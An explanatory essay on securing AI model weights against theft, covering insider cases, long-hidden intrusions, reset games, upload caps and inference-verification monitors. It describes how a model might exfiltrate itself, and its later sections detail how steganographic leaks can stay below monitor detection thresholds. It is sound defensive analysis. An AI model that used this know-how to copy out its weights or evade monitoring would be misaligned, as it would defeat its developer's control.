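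Ding's punishment was lighter than the first charges suggested. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the judge didn't consider him a flight risk and left him free until sentencing. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's reason, that the evidence didn't show Ding knew or intended his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000.

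The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

On 19 October, almost four and a half years after the first uploads, the State Department sanctioned his company and four others. One of the four is MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor that the department accuses of funding his company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested, but The Wire China describes an agreement that gave it a 7 percent stake.

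While promoting his company in China in 2023, Ding told a colleague, "I won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now." The risk of arrest was real to him, as it might not be to a hacker working from home, but it didn't stop him from copying the files or from going back that December.

### A thief inside the data center

Guards can also intercept someone who enters a data center and copies the weights to a small storage device. Here Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Those rules require responders to answer an alarm within 5 minutes if the protected material is in open storage, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers when the room is empty. The longer limit fits the timing model because a thief has to open the container first.

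How much a thief can copy in that time depends on the device. The following figures use typical write speeds and assume that the alarm goes off when copying begins and that the server can supply data fast enough.

| Device | Writing speed | Copied in 5 minutes | Copied in 15 minutes | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 100 MB/s | 30 GB | 90 GB | 5.6 hours |
| Ordinary hard disk | 200 MB/s | 60 GB | 180 GB | 2.8 hours |
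| Fast portable drive | 2 GB/s | 600 GB | 1.8 TB | 17 minutes |

A five-minute response would come before any of these devices could finish copying the full two-terabyte file. If the thief had already shrunk the file to half a terabyte, the fast drive could copy it in a little over four minutes.

Even then the guards may still have time, because the thief has to leave. Until the data goes somewhere else, the only stolen copy is on the device the thief is carrying, and guards can recover it by seizing the device. To help keep both the thief and the data inside, the draft standard requires pairs of interlocking doors at every entrance and exit and bans wireless equipment. But a memory card the size of a fingernail is easy to hide, and an authorized employee may not set off an alarm. The draft therefore requires two authorized people to be present at all times, which works unless they collude.

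Thiergart and colleagues also want the most sensitive network to have no connection to outside networks. A remote attacker would then usually need an accomplice on the site, whom guards can catch. But tampered equipment from a supplier could do some of the accomplice's work. The encrypted links between sites are another possible way in, and the draft leaves open whether anyone can secure such links over long distances against a state.

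### An AI model as the adversary

Thiergart and colleagues describe AI models that might try to copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". Their draft has no measures specific to this threat yet, though they expect defenses against states to cover much of it. Guards can't arrest a model, but its developer controls the machines it runs on and can shut down every copy at once, which no victim can do to a foreign hacking group. That advantage lasts only until a copy gets out. Restarting the same model may also bring back the same behavior, so the developer has to find and correct the cause first. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argues that no containment could hold a superhuman AI system indefinitely, but that strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

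## Intruders who stay hidden for months

Defenders can't respond to an intruder until they notice that something is wrong. The timing model assumes that the first alarm comes during the attack, and that the attack lasts minutes or hours. But an intruder in a computer network can sometimes stay hidden for a year, which a burglar outside a vault could hardly do, and may use that time to find the server that holds the model weights and steal a password for it. By the time the theft begins, the intruder has already passed most of the barriers.

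### Presence time and theft time

Presence time runs from the intruder's first access to the start of the theft. Theft time runs from the first act of theft that a sensor could detect, such as a program reading the whole weights file, until a usable copy exists outside the owner's control. Suppose an intruder spends 200 days in a network and then needs three hours to copy and send the file. If the only working sensor monitors the file, responders have three hours to stop the theft. The 200 days don't help them because no sensor detected the intruder during that time, just as guards at a vault gain no time from drilling they haven't detected.

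An alarm on day 50, however, would leave 150 days before the theft began, and almost any response would be fast enough. Nearly all of the presence time therefore lies before the critical detection point, the last moment when an alarm still leaves enough time to stop the theft. The presence time helps the defender only if a sensor can detect the intruder before that point. Once the copying starts, responders have only the theft time in which to stop it.

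Security companies publish dwell time, the time from an intruder's first access to detection, whether or not the theft is already complete. Detection after 122 days is early enough to stop a theft that would have happened on day 200, but 112 days too late to stop one that happened on day 10.

Few public records show both when an intruder first stole data and when the intrusion was discovered. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, examined 1,795 publicly reported incidents of hacking or malware from 2016 and earlier. Only five gave an exact time from the first compromise to the first theft of data. Four of those also gave an exact discovery time, and in all four the theft came before the discovery. The theft and the discovery came 2 and 15 days after the compromise in one case, 7 and 10 days in another, two weeks and a month in the third, and two months and a year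 in the fourth. This is weak evidence that alarms usually come too late, because the cases are few and old, and they exclude intrusions stopped before any theft, which have no theft date.

### What the dwell-time figures show

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant thinks the overall rise probably reflects the number of these long operations among its cases. A state trying to steal model weights would presumably behave like other spies, so the 122-day median is more relevant to an AI developer than the overall one.

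A short dwell time doesn't necessarily mean the victim has good sensors, because attackers sometimes reveal themselves. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, outsiders told them in 34 percent, and the attackers told them in 14 percent. In ransomware cases, the attackers told them 44 percent of the time. If a gang steals records and sends its ransom demand on day five, the dwell time is five days even if the victim's sensors detected nothing.

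### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of break-ins that Google's investigators had been working on since March 2025. The victims were American organizations, most notably law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. Google attributes the break-ins to hackers with suspected links to China, who remained undetected for 393 days on average. Their backdoor, BRICKSTORM, is a program that lets an intruder return at will.

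The intruders preferred to install it on appliances, which are special-purpose machines such as firewalls. Most appliances can't run the detection software that companies put on ordinary computers, and security teams often don't monitor them or even keep a complete list of them. From there the intruders used legitimate passwords to reach the servers that manage a company's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same hardware.

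Such a server can clone a virtual machine. In at least two cases, the intruders cloned machines that held passwords or controlled logins so they could extract files from the clones. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside never ran. In an example log, the intruder gave the clone command at 3:37:40, had a complete clone at 3:42:07 and had deleted it by 4:05:47. An alarm on the command would have given responders four and a half minutes to prevent the copy and 28 minutes to find the clone before it was deleted. The log doesn't show when any stolen files left the network, so the theft may have taken longer, but it probably took up a tiny part of an intrusion of this kind.

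The intruders also read the email of key people, including developers and system administrators, and downloaded source code as compressed archives.

### F5 and the expired logs

F5 makes the BIG-IP products that many large organizations use to direct traffic to their applications. On 9 August 2025 it learned that hackers working for a state had broken into its systems. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator dated 15 October, describes "long-term, persistent access". The intruders took portions of the BIG-IP source code, information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed, and technical details about a small percentage of its customers.

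The filing gives no start date. Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) cites people whom F5 had briefed, who dated the break-in to late 2023, which would make the stay about 20 months. RTTNews' *F5 Breach Linked to China-Backed Hackers* reports that F5 told customers the hackers had been there for at least 12 months, which fits the longer figure. People familiar with the matter also told Claims Journal that the intruders had used BRICKSTORM.

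One of those people said the intruders went almost silent for more than a year after securing their access. Security logs are expensive to store, and some companies stop keeping them after about a year, so an intruder who waits long enough can still be inside after the record of the break-in has been deleted. F5 declined to comment on this account.

F5 could undo part of the loss by releasing fixes in October for serious flaws the intruders had read about. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) reports no sign that anyone had published the stolen files or exploited the flaws. However, the fixes came about two months after F5 discovered the intruders, and no update can undo the theft of the source code.

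### Volt Typhoon's five years

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that hid its traffic behind hijacked American routers, has stayed even longer in some networks. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency and its partners, reports signs that the group kept access to some networks for at least five years. The victims mainly provide communications, energy, transport and water. The American agencies believe that the group stays in these networks so that it can disrupt services during a crisis, an aim closer to sabotage than to theft.

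The group stole passwords repeatedly. It probably copied the database of user accounts and scrambled passwords from three of one victim's servers over four years, and it copied another victim's database twice in nine months. CISA and its partners think the group did this to keep its stolen logins current. Each new theft gives the defender another chance to notice. One theft is enough to take a single AI model, but a thief who also wants the next model has a reason to stay.

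### The intruders missing from the statistics

Investigators can calculate dwell time only for intruders who have been found. Suppose 100 intruders break into companies. Defenders find 40 of them after 14 days and another 20 after 120 days, while the remaining 40 are still hidden after 1,000 days. The median dwell time is 14 days for the 60 known cases but 120 days for all 100.

Suppose the companies search harder and uncover 30 of the hidden intruders. The median for the known cases rises from 14 days to 120, even though no intruder has become stealthier. A rising median can therefore be a sign of better detection.

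The same thing may happen with BRICKSTORM, since each discovery would add another long stay to the statistics. The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM* reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects many organizations that look for the intruders to find that the intruders have been active for some time. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expects companies may keep finding traces for at least two years.

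The date an intrusion began is also uncertain. Mandiant warns that victims who keep logs for the standard 90 days cannot tell how an intruder got in more than a year earlier. If the oldest surviving trace is more recent than the break-in, the calculated dwell time is too short. In several cases the BRICKSTORM intruders had already removed their backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. A victim without such backups might have dated the intrusion wrongly or missed it.

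### Whether a long stay favors the intruder

Every day in a network is another day on which something may give the intruder away. If the chance of detection is s per day, independent from day to day, the chance of detection within n days is

D = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the defender had even a 1 percent chance of catching an intruder each day, it would find half of all intruders within 69 days, and an intruder who stayed for 393 days would have a 1 − 0.99³⁹³ ≈ 98 percent chance of getting caught. A long stay would then be foolish, and an average of 393 days would be hard to explain.

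The weak assumption is that detection on one day is independent of detection on another. A sensor that misses an intruder on Monday because it doesn't cover the machine he is using will miss him on Tuesday for the same reason. If a share q of intruders use a method the sensors cannot detect, the chance of detection is (1 − q)D, which never exceeds 1 − q however long they stay. With q at 0.1, the chance is 88 percent after 393 days and can never exceed 90 percent.

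As time passes, intruders the sensors cannot detect make up a larger share of those who remain. In this example, the sensors cannot detect ten of the 100 intruders. After 393 days, fewer than two of the other 90 remain uncaught, so about 85 percent of the remaining intruders are undetectable. Doubling the daily chance of catching each of the 90, from 1 to 2 percent, would raise the share of all intruders caught within 393 days only from 88 to 90 percent. Halving the number of undetectable intruders, by putting sensors on machines that had none, would raise that share from 88 to 93 percent.

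Intruders can also make themselves harder to detect by doing very little. Yoder and colleagues found a version of BRICKSTORM with a timer that stopped it contacting its operators until a set date months away. The intruders installed it after the victim had begun investigating them. CISA and its partners suspect that Volt Typhoon sometimes avoided using stolen logins outside normal working hours, when their use would have looked unusual. A 1 percent daily chance of detection may therefore be realistic for an active intruder but far too high for a dormant one.

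A fair comparison also has to include the theft itself, since an intruder whom no sensor noticed for months may still set off an alarm while copying the file. Let a be the chance that such an alarm comes early enough for responders to interrupt the theft. If detection at any time before the theft leads to the intruder's removal, the probability of interruption is

P(I) = (1 − q)D + [1 − (1 − q)D] × a

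Suppose the chance of detecting the copying, a, is 0.5 for an intruder who begins copying on the first day. If he instead waits 100 days, with a 1 percent chance of detection each day, the chance that he is detected during the wait, D, is 0.63. But in that time he may learn which actions trigger alarms and when large transfers are normal, which could reduce a to 0.1.

| Share of intruders the sensors can't see | Theft on first day | Theft after 100 days, nothing learned | Theft after 100 days, alarms studied |
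|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

Waiting always helps the defender if the intruders learn nothing from it. If they learn enough to reduce a to 0.1, waiting helps the defender only while fewer than about 30 percent of them are invisible to the sensors. An intruder who knows that the sensors can't detect him has a strong reason to wait.

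No defender knows q, because invisible intruders are missing from the records, but defenders can reduce it. Yoder and colleagues recommend listing every appliance and checking its internet traffic. An appliance's management address should normally contact the internet only to fetch updates and send crash reports to its maker, so any other outgoing connection is worth investigating. F5 has since put detection software on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of its own network.

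### Insiders and repeated small thefts

Physical security has always had to deal with insiders. An employee can work at a site for years before deciding to steal, then wait for a day when a sensor is broken, or break one in advance. Linwei Ding had been at Google for more than two years when he made his first known uploads. An analyst therefore starts the clock at the first malicious act rather than the employee's first day at work, which is the same separation of presence time from theft time. North Korean IT workers are also insiders, since the employer gives them their passwords.

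Nuclear security specialists also distinguish between abrupt theft, where the thief takes everything at once, and protracted theft, where the thief takes a little at a time. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in roughly two dozen thefts over several months. The institute's accounts allowed for some loss during processing, and he kept the amounts he took within that allowance. Police caught him by chance when they arrested acquaintances of his for a different theft.

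Each trip past the gate gives the guards another chance to catch a thief. If they had a 2 percent chance of catching Smirnov each time, their chance of catching him within 25 trips would have been 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 percent. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. At Smirnov's pace, stealing that much would have taken about seven years and more than 400 trips, and the guards would almost certainly have caught him by then.

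A digital thief can also send a file out in small pieces to stay below an alarm threshold. Smirnov's arrest came late but still undid his theft, because the police recovered the uranium. If a defender shuts out a file thief halfway through, the thief keeps everything already sent.

### FlipIt and resets on a schedule

A defender who can't tell whether an intruder is present can still reinstall software and change passwords at regular intervals, in case there is one. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this situation as a game, motivated by attackers who can steal entire cryptographic keys without the victim noticing.

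Two players, a defender and an attacker, compete for control of a resource such as a server. Either can take control at any time by making a move. Each player's score is the share of time it is in control minus the average cost of its moves. In the basic game, neither player sees the other's moves, so each has to decide whether to move without knowing who is in control. As a result, the defender may reset a server it already controls.

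The simplest version has fixed schedules. Suppose the defender resets the server every t_D days and the attacker breaks in every t_A days, with neither knowing when the other's schedule starts. If resets are at least as frequent as break-ins, each break-in lasts half a reset interval on average, and the attacker's share of the time is

t_D / (2t_A)

If the defender resets the system every 30 days and the attacker breaks in every 180, the attacker controls it for 30/360 of the time, or about 8 percent.

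Farhang and Grossklags extend the game by adding the three times from Schwartau's time-based security: protection time p, detection time d and reaction time r. They also change how the defender plays. Instead of resetting blindly, the defender checks the system every t_D days and resets it only after detecting a compromise. If t_D is no greater than t_A − p − d − r, the attacker's share becomes

(t_D/2 + d + r) / t_A

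With the same schedules, and with three days for detection and two for the reset, the share is 20/180, or about 11 percent. The formula no longer includes protection time, so a defender who checks this often gains nothing from a slightly stronger barrier unless it also makes break-ins rarer. If checks are much rarer than attacks, so that t_D is at least t_A + p + d + r, the defender's share is (t_A + 2p)/(2t_D), which depends on protection time but not on detection or reaction time.

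Checks cost money, so the defender shouldn't check as often as possible. If an attack comes every t_A days and a check costs as much as losing control for c days, the best interval among schedules with frequent checks is √(2t_A·c) days. With an attack every 180 days and a check that costs as much as one day of lost control, the best interval is about 19 days.

This model puts the defender at a disadvantage by assuming that an attack can't be detected before it succeeds. But it also favors the defender by assuming that a check after a successful attack always finds the intruder. Farhang and Grossklags leave missed detections to future work. Checking achieves nothing against the share q of intruders whom no sensor can detect, but a blind reset can still evict them. This is a strong argument for blind resets, even though they are more wasteful.

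The reset has to clean every machine the intruder controls. The BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through one infected appliance and kept at least two others in reserve. If a reset has an 80 percent chance of cleaning each of three machines, independently of the others, it removes the intruder only about half the time.

### Why a reset doesn't undo a theft

Both games score players by their time in control. That measure suits a server that a spy wants to keep reading or a saboteur wants to be able to switch off, but it suits model weights badly. In the example with blind resets, the attacker is in control 8 percent of the time, which averages 15 days per break-in. A thief who needs three hours can copy the file on the first afternoon, and the reset two weeks later won't recover the copy.

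Resets can still prevent a theft that takes longer than the interval between them. Suppose the defender resets every day, so that each break-in gives the intruder 12 hours of access on average, and the file takes 72 hours to send. The intruder can resume the transfer at each break-in, so the theft takes about six break-ins. If they happen once every 180 days, the sixth comes about two and a half years after the first, by which time the model may have lost much of its value. If the file took only three hours to send, the intruder would have a seven in eight chance of finishing during the first break-in.

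## How the size of model weights restores a measurable delay

Whether a stolen file takes three hours or 72 to send depends on its size and on how much data can leave the network. Let S be the size of the file, B the amount of data that may leave in a day, and c the share of that outflow that can carry stolen data without anyone noticing. The transfer time in days is

T = S / (c × B)

If the thief compresses the file by a factor of k before sending it, its size falls from S to S/k, and the transfer takes 1/k as long.

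Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the company's servers send customers four terabytes of answers a day. A thief who could use the whole outflow would finish in half a day. If using more than 1 percent of it would attract attention, the theft would take 50 days, or 12.5 if the thief first shrinks the file to half a terabyte.

Transfer time is the closest thing a computer network has to the tested delay of a steel door. It is an imposed delay, so a better exploit may get the thief to the file sooner but doesn't speed up the transfer. An engineer can set B by choosing a cable and test the result. S and c are less certain. Researchers have found that a thief could compress model weights before sending them, so the owner has to guess the smallest S that would still be worth stealing. c depends on how well the owner can tell stolen data from ordinary traffic.

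### Capping the outflow

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2024 for the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a detailed early case for a strict upload limit. He presents the basic idea as already well known. A limit on traffic hardly protects emails and source code, because they are small compared with the traffic of a busy company. Model weights are much larger. If the total data leaving the servers stays below the size of the weights, even an intruder who controls every server can't get the whole file out over the network.

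The developer also has to serve its customers under the limit, so the idea depends on how much text the model generates in its lifetime. Greenblatt starts from a common rule of thumb that training uses about 20 tokens of text per weight. He expects a developer's best model to generate at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens as it was trained on, and perhaps far fewer, because a company that planned to use the model more heavily would have spent more on training a better one.

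For example, a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights would be trained on about 20 trillion tokens. If it then generated another 20 trillion for customers, at about four bytes each, 80 terabytes would leave the building. That is 40 times the size of the weights file, so the developer would have to reduce the outflow greatly.

Greenblatt suggests several ways to reduce the data that leaves the servers. Customers already have their own questions, so the servers needn't send those back. Rejected drafts and the model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside the protected network. The largest saving would come from compression with a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. One copy of the weak model runs inside the network and another outside. The inner copy predicts the strong model's answer token by token, and the servers send out only the information needed to correct its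 predictions. The outer copy makes the same predictions and applies the corrections to recover the full answer. Tokens that the weak model predicts correctly with confidence require sending almost no data.

Greenblatt thinks this might, optimistically, reduce answers to 0.1 bits per token. The 20 trillion tokens would then take up 250 gigabytes, an eighth of the file. A more popular model that wrote a trillion tokens a day would send out 12.5 gigabytes a day, so a thief who used all of it would need 160 days to steal two terabytes, or 40 days for a half-terabyte version. The scheme works less well for small, cheap models that companies train for heavy use, because their files are smaller and they produce more output.

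Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far a model's answers can be compressed. When they asked a model to restate its answer briefly and then encoded the result with a language model, the text shrank to about 3 percent of its original size. At four bytes per token, this is roughly one bit per token, ten times Greenblatt's optimistic figure. In a more extreme scheme, a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave. On school mathematics problems, the small model then solved 23 percent of those that it had first got wrong and the large model had got right. It solved 19 percent when it answered its own questions instead, so most of the improvement came from the extra reasoning rather than the ten bits.

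Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that an upload limit could, at fairly low cost, ensure that attackers would have to bypass the data center's physical security to get the weights. He estimated about a 60 percent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees. He warned that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the proposal.

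He would enforce the limit with cables that physically cannot carry more than a low rate of data, and split the signal so that several independent systems, preferably built from different hardware, can count the data leaving. He also suggests regularly reordering the weights in a way that doesn't change the model's answers. Pieces copied before and after a reordering would not fit together unless the thief worked out how the order had changed, which would make it harder to resume an interrupted transfer.

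At least one developer, Anthropic, has adopted upload limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which cites the company's May 2025 announcement that it was activating its "AI Safety Level 3" protections. The paper doesn't give the size of the limit, so readers can't use it to calculate a transfer time.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for protecting weights against states includes a physical cap on how fast data can leave. The weights, and the few systems that need direct access to them, sit in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, and hardware at the boundary of each enclave enforces the cap. The cap is meant to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", which an alarm cannot do.

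The draft leaves each organization to calculate its own cap from the size of the model and the threat it faces. If the smallest version worth stealing is half a terabyte, and the developer wants a thief to need a year even when using the whole outflow, then in the formula c is 1 and B is 500/365, or about 1.4 gigabytes a day. That would let the model send out about 340 million tokens a day at four bytes per token, or about 110 billion at 0.1 bits per token, which is still much less than a trillion.

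Such a cap would be too tight for a large public service, but Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose models do AI research inside the company. Most of those models' output never has to leave the enclave. If the output that does have to leave is not much smaller than the weights, the draft requires other controls.

The cap also restricts the developer's own work. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly, and any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. But using disks turns a large export back into a physical object that guards can watch and search for.

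### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer that can't reduce B very far can try to reduce c instead. An intruder who controls the server that runs a model could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Software that searches for strange-looking text would catch only crude attempts, so Rinberg and colleagues check whether the answer is one that the model would have given.

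A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server draws one at random. A starting number called the seed determines every draw. Given the same model, question and seed, an honest server should produce almost exactly the same answer again. Inference verification uses this repeatability to check the server in five steps.

1. A gateway between the server and the outside world records every question and answer, together with the seed and the versions of the model and software.

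2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random, so that the intruder can't predict which answers it will check.

3. The verification server runs each question and answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position. It already has the complete answer, so it can process all the positions at once. This makes checking an answer several times cheaper than writing one.

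4. Where the two tokens differ, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce the one that the customer received.

5. If the differences are too unlikely, the security team investigates. Software can also withhold the answer and generate a new one, slow down the customer's traffic or isolate the server.

The fourth step is necessary because even an uncompromised server can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of customers sharing a machine. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

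An intruder who wants to avoid ever setting off the check can choose only among tokens that it would accept. If Aₜ is the number of acceptable tokens at position t, the answer can't carry more than

log₂A₁ + log₂A₂ + log₂A₃ + …

hidden bits, one term for each token. A position with only one acceptable token contributes log₂1, which is zero. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding leaves a real choice at only about 2 percent of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of those, an answer could carry at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 if the intruder could send any token at all.

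The limit depends only on the number of available choices, not on how the intruder hides the data. But the 2 percent figure comes from ordinary questions, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an accomplice posing as a customer might find questions that leave more choices open.

The verification server doesn't have to check every message. If 1 percent of messages contain stolen data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of about 12,500 has the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day, so even the larger sample is only 0.0025 percent of a day's messages. The difficulty lies in recognizing that a sampled message contains stolen data.

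### From one day to 200

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before people can step in. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives an incident team time to notice and act. A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost much of its value. Rinberg and colleagues want verification to force the thief either to leak quickly, which would expose him, or to leak slowly enough to stay hidden.

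They tested the method on four openly available models with roughly 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 questions from real chats. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder who avoided detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel. In the formula, c falls from 1 to 0.005. The time needed to steal a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic therefore rises from about one day to more than 200. (They print "1000Gb", which would normally mean gigabits, but the arithmetic works only with gigabytes.)

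The 200-day figure may be too low. A typical token takes up about four bytes of text but can carry at most about two bytes of hidden data. Even without verification, a thief who had to send text could therefore use only about half of those 1,000 gigabytes.

The false alarms are a bigger problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻² percent in another, a hundredfold difference. Even the lower rate means one false alarm for every 10,000 tokens checked. If the verification server checked 1 percent of a trillion tokens a day, it would wrongly flag a million tokens daily. No security team could investigate each one, so the method needs a rule for combining many small pieces of evidence. Rinberg and colleagues leave that rule to whoever runs the system.

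### Combining weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) propose such a rule in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-authored Rinberg's study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

An alarm for every mismatched token would be useless because honest servers produce mismatches too. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replayed answers from honest servers, between 41 and 87 percent of answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. Most mismatches occurred where two tokens were almost tied. A mismatch where one token was clearly ahead is harder to explain as rounding, so they count the answers that contain one.

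Their monitor keeps a running score, M, which starts at 1. After each answer it updates the score:

new M = old M × [1 + λ(A − q)]

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. q is a cautious upper limit on how often such mismatches occur in answers from a server known to be honest. The monitor sets λ from earlier answers, and a larger λ makes the score react more strongly.

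If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, an answer with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. For an honest server with a mismatch rate of exactly 0.1, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a compromised server produces a suspicious mismatch in half of its answers, the score typically passes 200 after about 11 answers.

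The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that an honest server's score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that level, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another half a percent for the possibility that they have set q too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. The guarantee holds only while customers keep asking similar questions and the developer doesn't change the software or hardware, so the developer may need to measure q again after an update. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch.

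They tested it on four open models against two kinds of intruder. The weaker intruder doesn't know the seed, so he can't tell which mismatches will look innocent. In 1,000 simulated streams for each model, the monitor detected him every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no alarms in the corresponding streams from honest servers.

The stronger intruder knows the seed and can limit himself to near-ties. The table shows how often the monitor detected him within 250 answers at the middle and highest of the three leak rates tested.

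| Model | Middle rate, bits per token | Streams caught | Highest rate, bits per token | Streams caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.024 | 0% | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.017 | 0% | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor failed on the two models with the most rounding noise, which makes an intruder harder to detect. About 1.7 percent of their tokens mismatched in honest replays, compared with about 0.5 percent for the other two models. The two noisier models both have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for each token, but four models are too few to show that this design caused the failures.

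A developer might reduce that cover by making its servers' answers more repeatable. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question with the same seed to a commercial OpenAI model 1,000 times, and the answers diverged at about 5 percent of the points where they could. For a small Llama model on the researchers' own machines, the figure was 0.2 percent.

Keeping the seed away from the server an intruder is likely to control would also turn the stronger intruder into the weaker one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if the intruder took over the whole server. Their simulated accomplices also needed the token probabilities that some services return with each answer. Withholding those probabilities would block this method of receiving the data, but the channel could in principle still be used.

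They also built a simple alarm from Rinberg's classification of tokens. It went off at the first token that was unlikely under the seed and low in the model's ranking. It missed every stream from the weaker intruder and gave a false alarm on nearly every honest stream. The false alarms were almost inevitable because the streams were so long. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 answers contain about 70,000 tokens. At one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, an honest stream would produce seven on average, and fewer than one stream in 1,000 would produce none. The result counts against this alarm rule, which Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed, but not against their limit on how much data can leave.

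### A terabyte and a key

The monitor never detected the stronger intruder at 0.03 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B. If he could sustain that rate undetected, the time he needed would depend on the size of what he wanted to steal.

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 0.03 bits per token, sending it would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If the service wrote a trillion tokens a day and the intruder used all of them, the transfer would take 267 days. The transfer-time formula gives the same answer. A token takes up about 32 bits of text, so c is 0.03/32, or about 0.0009, and B is four terabytes a day.

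At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit cryptographic key would take about 8,500 tokens to send, or around 30 answers of the average length in the experiment. The 250 answers in which the monitor detected nothing could have carried eight such keys.

| | One-terabyte model | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Size in bits | 8 × 10¹² | 256 |
| Tokens needed at 0.03 bits each | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | About 8,500 |
| Answers needed, at about 280 tokens each | Nearly a trillion | About 30 |
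| Time at a trillion tokens a day | 267 days | Less than a thousandth of a second |

The evidence is much stronger for the key than for the model. Stealing the key requires no more than the 250 answers that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, whereas stealing the model would take nearly four billion times as many. Signs of theft too weak to notice in 250 answers may add up over a million, so the intruder might well get caught long before day 267. But the monitor missed almost every stream at 0.046 bits per token on OLMoE, and at that rate stealing a terabyte would take about 170 days.

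Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates could slow the theft of weights enough to matter but do not protect small secrets. The slowdown therefore protects weights much better than keys, though the owner can replace keys after discovering the theft and can't revoke weights.

### Transfer time against response time

Suppose a developer needs three days to detect and stop a leak. The table compares those three days with the time needed to transfer the one-terabyte model at 1,000 gigabytes a day. The tenfold compression is an assumption.

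| Situation | Transfer time | Share of the file gone after three days |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 1 day | All of it |
| Verification | 200 days | 1.5% |
| Verification, thief compresses the file tenfold | 20 days | 15% |
| The same, with ten times the traffic | 2 days | All of it |

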